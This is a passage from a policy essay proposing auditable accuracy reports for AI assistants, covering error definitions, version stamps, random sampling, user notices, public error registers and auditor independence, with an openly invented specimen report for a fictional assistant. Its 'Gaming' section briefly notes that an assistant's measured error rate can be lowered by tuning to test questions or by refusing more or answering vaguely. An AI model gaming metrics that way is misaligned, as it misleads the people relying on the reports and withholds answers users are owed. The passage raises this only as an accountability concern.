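In 2024, 14 companies submitted reports of this kind to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, covering the same 100 items that the plan uses. A year later, the index's researchers asked 23 companies for reports and got seven, according to Wan and colleagues. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said its staff were too busy, and another said it wasn't an AI developer.

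The items have changed too. The 2025 index includes items on whether a company publishes a change log and a summary of users' feedback, but it has replaced the items on justifying and appealing enforcement decisions. None of the 100 items covers how often users get a wrong answer.

Many companies now publish detailed safety tests, but outsiders can't connect the results to the product they use. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine AI developers. All nine offer dated or numbered versions through their APIs, and seven publish numerical safety results. None lets an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one the company tested. Seven of the nine also run a chatbot, and none of those says exactly which version the chatbot uses. Even an unchanged name can be misleading. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in its API for 19 months while changing the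 model behind it through ten releases.

### Why an answer is not like a post

Social media reports are an imperfect model for reports on AI assistants. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) points out that a chatbot answers one person at a time, on request, and that most of its moderation happens before the answer appears, where the user can't see it. Social media companies usually moderate a post after it is up. Appel concludes that these are mostly differences of degree for regulation. That seems right for audits and researchers' access to data, but a report on an assistant has to count different things.

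Anyone who sees a false public post can point it out, but an AI assistant's false answer is usually private, and the person who reads it may be the only one outside the company who has it. A public record of an assistant's errors therefore can't simply copy the EU's database of moderation decisions. It has to describe the errors without reproducing conversations.

Companies can also take a post down, but deleting an assistant's false answer achieves little once a user has read it, and the assistant may give the next person the same false answer in different words. Counting removals would therefore be pointless. The report should instead cover whether the assistant stops making the error and whether the people who read it learn that it was wrong.

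Sampling is easier for an AI assistant than for Facebook. Facebook has to sample views instead of posts, but an answer in a private chat usually has one reader, so a random sample of answers is also a random sample of what users saw.

### Nine items for a report

The table lists nine items that would make a company's claims about accuracy checkable. The last column contains new proposals.

| Item | Where the idea comes from | What is new here |
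|---|---|---|
| Definition of an error | Zornetta: criteria that the company doesn't write | Results under both definitions for one quarter after a change |
| Version record | Abraham and Bucknall: logs of every kind of change | A version stamp on each answer in the app |
| Error rate by topic and language | Santa Clara Principles: numbers by category; Bommasani and colleagues: random sampling | Random numbers from a public draw |
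| Catch rate | Bommasani and colleagues: total violations against detected ones | The same comparison for wrong answers |
| Time to correction | The EU's reports on moderation, which give median times | Counting from the first wrong answer, and retests with new wording |
| Notice | Santa Clara Principles: notice to users whose posts a company removes | Notice to users who received a wrong answer |
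| Error reports | Santa Clara Principles: appeals; the FDA's database | Reports from anyone affected, with published outcomes |
| Register of errors | Zornetta: links between totals and individual records | A public list of false statements, without users' words |
| Independent auditor | *Frontier AI Auditing* and the state attorneys general: freedom to publish | A public explanation whenever the auditor changes |

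### Defining an error

The report needs to define an error before it gives an error rate, because the definition can affect the rate more than the assistant's quality does. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI scribes, which are products that draft a doctor's notes from a consultation. An AI model proposed possible errors in 565 notes. Two models then tried to refute the more important ones, and a third settled disagreements. By this strict standard, 31% of the notes had at least one error.

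The researchers then reviewed a fifth of the notes again, using the same evidence and reviewing model but lenient instructions instead of strict ones. The share of proposed errors that the reviewer upheld rose from 9% to 79%, and the share of notes found to contain an error rose from 28% to 97%. The strict figure isn't necessarily right, because a doctor on the research team checked nine important errors that the strict panel had rejected and judged all nine to be real.

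Fox and colleagues published every prompt, model version and confirmed error, so others can repeat the count. AI companies should also publish their grading rules, and someone else should write those rules. Zornetta argues that platforms that define their own standards supply the answer against which auditors judge them. She recommends that companies, regulators and other interested groups develop common criteria together.

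An answer about voting could count as wrong if it conflicts with the election office's published rules on the day it was given, outdated if it would have been right under earlier rules, and incomplete if it omits a required step. The criteria should also say which errors are severe, such as a wrong dose or a missed deadline. If a definition changes, reporting results under both the old and new definitions for a quarter would keep readers from mistaking the change for an improvement in the assistant.

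### Recording versions and sampling the log

Every answer in the app should carry a short version stamp that changes whenever the company alters the model, the hidden instructions, the filters or the search tools. Abraham and Bucknall propose that companies log all such changes within a fixed time, update their documentation when the assistant's behavior drifts, and repeat their full evaluation after a large change in what it can do or refuses to do.

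Outsiders have to take the company's word for a version label unless something ties the label to the model. The hosting company Replicate identifies each model version by its hash and keeps old versions available, so a tester who has recorded the hash can return to the same version later. This shows that permanent version labels are practical. For a closed model, outsiders would still need a technical proof that the labelled version produced the answer.

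To measure the error rate, the company would first publish a hash of its log at the end of each quarter. The auditor would then draw a random sample of answers from the log, using numbers from a public source such as a lottery, so that neither side could choose which answers were graded. The company would keep the sample for two years so that a later auditor or a regulator could grade it again. It would also publish the number of answers graded in each group, the number wrong and each group's share of real use, which would let any reader redo the calculation.

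The same sample gives the catch rate if the company has already handed over a list of the answers its own checks flagged.

The report should measure time to correction both from the first wrong answer in the log and from the moment somebody noticed the error. A correction should count only if the assistant answers several reworded versions of the question correctly. Testers should ask again 30 days later with new wording.

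### Telling users, and hearing from them

The Santa Clara Principles call for a company that removes a post to notify the person who wrote it. When an AI assistant gives a wrong answer, the user who received it needs to know. The notice should identify the answer, give the correct information with a source, and explain how to object if the correction is wrong. It should appear in the original conversation, in the user's language.

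A company should have to notify people only about severe errors, because they would soon ignore the notices if they got one for every wrong film date. To find the people affected, the company would search recent answers for the same false statement. It would miss some people and notify others by mistake, so it should report how many it identified and how many it reached. No AI company appears to send such notices routinely, and this is probably the hardest item to get right.

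Anyone should be able to report an error, including people who aren't customers, such as an election official or someone the assistant has falsely accused of a crime. They should get a decision with reasons and, if they disagree, a review by a different person. There is a precedent for publishing the results. Automattic, which owns the social network Tumblr, reports how many appeals were approved, rejected or invalid, covering appeals both from users whose content it had moderated and from people who had reported content.

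The number of reports is a poor guide to the error rate, since it might rise only because the company has made the reporting button easier to find.

Each confirmed error would get a row in a public register. The row would list the false statement, its topic and language, the version stamp, how the error was found, and the dates of the first wrong answer, the discovery and the correction. Outsiders could then check the report's totals against the rows.

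This adapts Zornetta's main recommendation for the EU's rules. She wants platforms to explain how the totals in their reports follow from their records in the public database, and auditors to compare the two. Regulators could automate part of the work. If a platform says it removed 10,000 hateful posts and found 80% of them with software, regulators can count the matching records with a simple query. Smaller platforms could generate their reports directly from the database, which would save work and prevent mismatches.

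### Protecting the auditor and the testers

The auditor should be free to publish and should mark any removals, but a company could still replace it, as X replaced FTI. In the US, a listed company that replaces its financial auditor must announce this within four business days and disclose recent disagreements. It must also ask the former auditor to state in a letter whether it agrees with the company's account, and file the letter publicly. Under a similar rule, an AI company could still dismiss a critical auditor, but it would have to disclose the dismissal and any recent disagreements.

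Outside testers need protection too. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or plausibly could. Cohere's terms prohibit it, although Cohere scored second for disclosure. Most of the others prohibit using the service to build competing products, which a company could stretch to cover comparative tests. A company that publishes an error rate should state in its terms that outsiders may test that rate.

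### A specimen report

Suppose a company says of its assistant, Wren, "We continually audit our answers for inaccurate content." The example report covers January to March 2027. Wren, the company and every figure are invented.

The last column names the outsiders who could check each line. It is based on an idea in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), which scores proposed disclosures about models' written reasoning from 1 (readers have to trust the company completely) to 5 (outsiders can fully verify the information).

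| Line | Invented entry | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Definition of an error | Public standard, version 1.0, by an outside panel | Any reader |
| 2. The audit | Software screened every answer, and staff completed 12 of 13 weekly reviews | Auditor, from work records |
| 3. Answers covered | 300 million with a checkable fact, out of 500 million | Auditor, from the log |
| 4. Error rate | 2.2%, give or take 0.4 points, and another 0.6% in dispute | Auditor, by regrading; readers, the arithmetic only |
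| 5. Catch rate | 20%, give or take 7 points | Auditor, from the log and flags; readers, the arithmetic only |
| 6. Drafts blocked as inaccurate | 1.5 million, of which 60% were in fact correct | Auditor, from a sample |
| 7. Confirmed errors | 14,000: 7,500 from the company's audit, 6,200 from users, 300 from outside tests | Readers, by counting the register's rows |
| 8. Time to correction | Median of 3 days from discovery, 26 from the first wrong answer | Testers, for errors they reported; auditor, for the rest |
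| 9. Retests | 750 of 5,000 corrected errors came back with new wording | Testers, by asking again |
| 10. Notices | Reached 328,000 of 410,000 people who got a severe error | Users who got the answer; auditor |
| 11. Error reports | 52,000: 9,400 upheld, 31,000 rejected, 8,100 invalid, 3,500 open | People who sent reports; auditor |
| 12. Version record | 23 changes, two of them to the model | Testers, in part; auditor |
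| 13. Auditor's conclusion | Lines 2 to 12 are materially correct (reasonable assurance); second year with this auditor | Any reader, on the auditor's own website |

A second table would show where the error rate and catch rate come from. A real one would have more topics and a row for each major language.

| Group | Share of answers | Graded | Wrong | Wrong and already flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
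| Health, English | 8% | 3,000 | 45 | 27 |
| Health, other languages | 2% | 3,000 | 120 | 24 |
| Other topics, English | 72% | 3,000 | 60 | 12 |
| Other topics, other languages | 18% | 3,000 | 90 | 9 |

The error rates in the four groups are 1.5%, 4%, 2% and 3%. Weighting each by its share of answers gives the overall rate:

0.08 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 4% + 0.72 × 2% + 0.18 × 3% = 2.18%

Dividing the 315 wrong answers by the 12,000 graded would give 2.6%, which is too high because the sample deliberately includes extra answers from the small groups. With the same weighting, the wrong answers that the company had flagged make up 0.43% of all answers. Dividing that by the 2.18% of all answers that were wrong gives the catch rate of 20%.

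The company's claim is nearly true, since its staff missed only one weekly review. But its checks failed to catch four in five wrong answers, and users received about 6.5 million wrong answers in three months. The company could also truthfully say that it typically corrects errors within three days of discovering them, although a typical error had been appearing for nearly four weeks by then. People who asked about health in a language other than English got wrong answers more than twice as often as those who asked in English.

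The error rate and the catch rate are the two most informative lines in the report, and without an auditor readers would have to take both on trust. Outside testers could cast doubt on a false error rate only if it were far too low for the kinds of question they asked, and they couldn't test the catch rate at all. They could check corrections more easily. Someone who had reported a wrong answer could look for it in the register, ask Wren the question again in different words and, if the error was severe, see whether a notice arrived.

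### Privacy

Graders have to read real conversations, and people tell chatbots private things about their illnesses and marriages. In the specimen, graders would read 12,000 of 300 million answers, or 1 in 25,000 on average, but they would read 1 in 2,000 of the health answers that weren't in English. They could read the conversations on the company's premises, with names removed, and only their grades would leave the building.

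Some privacy risk would remain, though far less than with the 20 million conversations in the New York Times case. Users who delete a conversation should also be able to have it removed from the sample. The report should count these deletions, because otherwise a company could remove its worst answers and claim that users had deleted them.

Appel also mentions letting users donate their data for research. Donated conversations could provide public examples of graded answers, but not an error rate, since volunteers may use an assistant differently from other users.

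### Disputed truth

The report should cover only statements that graders can compare with an agreed source, such as a drug label or an election office's rules. No panel can settle every question people ask an assistant, and a company shouldn't have to call an answer wrong because it takes one side of a political argument. In the specimen, this limit excludes 200 million of Wren's 500 million answers.

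A company may be tempted to move difficult questions into the excluded group, so the auditor should check a sample of those answers too. The report should list answers that graders still disagree about on a separate line. If all of Wren's disputed answers were wrong, its error rate would be 2.8% instead of 2.2%.

Official sources can also be wrong or out of date. A user or the company should be able to challenge the source, and the register should record the change if the challenge succeeds.

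### Gaming

Companies will try to improve any number that customers and journalists watch. Abraham and Bucknall concede that a company could tune its assistant to a fixed set of test questions while its behavior elsewhere got worse. They suggest changing the questions regularly and giving trusted outsiders secret ones, which would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

An error rate from randomly sampled conversations is harder to manipulate, but an assistant can still lower it by refusing more questions or giving vaguer answers. The report should also include the share of questions the assistant declined and the share of answers that were incomplete. Wren's specimen includes neither figure, so a fall in its error rate next quarter would be hard to interpret.

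The register gives companies a reason not to look for errors, because a company that looks harder will list more of them and may look worse than a careless competitor. Newspapers should therefore compare companies by their error rates and use the register to see how each company handles the errors it knows about.

### Small companies

Grading 12,000 answers at five minutes each takes 1,000 hours, or 2,000 if two people grade each answer. A large AI company could easily afford this, but a start-up with six employees might not. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that social media companies spent heavily on their reports, but they left such costs out of their own plan.

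The Santa Clara Principles expect the longest list of figures only from the largest companies. A small AI company could publish the register and the version record, and grade 300 random answers once a year. The grading would take about 25 hours, or 50 if two people graded every answer. The sample would be too small to compare topics or languages, but large enough to reveal an error rate of 10%. A small company that sells medical or legal advice should do more, because its errors can cause greater harm.

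### Models that other people run

When someone builds an assistant on an open-weight model such as Llama, the model's developer doesn't see the conversations, so it can't report the error rate. Whoever runs the assistant and has the log should report it instead. The developer can still publish its own test results and a hash of the weights. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend making the developer's report available wherever people can get the model.

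The company running the model should also report any changes it makes to the model. Hosts often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, but of the seven hosting companies Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI says how precisely each model's numbers are stored. The scheme doesn't cover private use, such as running a model on your own laptop, and monitoring that would be far more intrusive than the errors justify.

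### What existing law could already require

The EU could require several of these items from OpenAI without a new law. ChatGPT's auditor under the DSA will be able to sample the log, and the European Commission could ask for error rates on elections and public health as evidence that OpenAI's safeguards work. The Commission can also publish guidelines on reducing particular risks, as it did for elections in 2024, and it could define an error in new guidelines.

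Zornetta's proposal that auditors compare reports with individual records would require a change to the EU's audit rules. Even then, it wouldn't help with ChatGPT, because search engines don't have to send their decisions to the EU database.

The version record could be based on the EU's AI Act, which already requires developers to document their models and reconsider them after major changes. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the rules give little guidance on which changes count. They designed their proposal to fill that gap, but describe its thresholds as only illustrative.

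In the US, regulators could demand that a company define an error rate it advertises and provide the evidence for it. They have much less power over a company that publishes no figure, and a law that forced it to publish one could conflict with the First Amendment.

No existing law appears to give users a general right to be told when an assistant has given them false information, or to require a company to publish its catch rate or a register of its errors.
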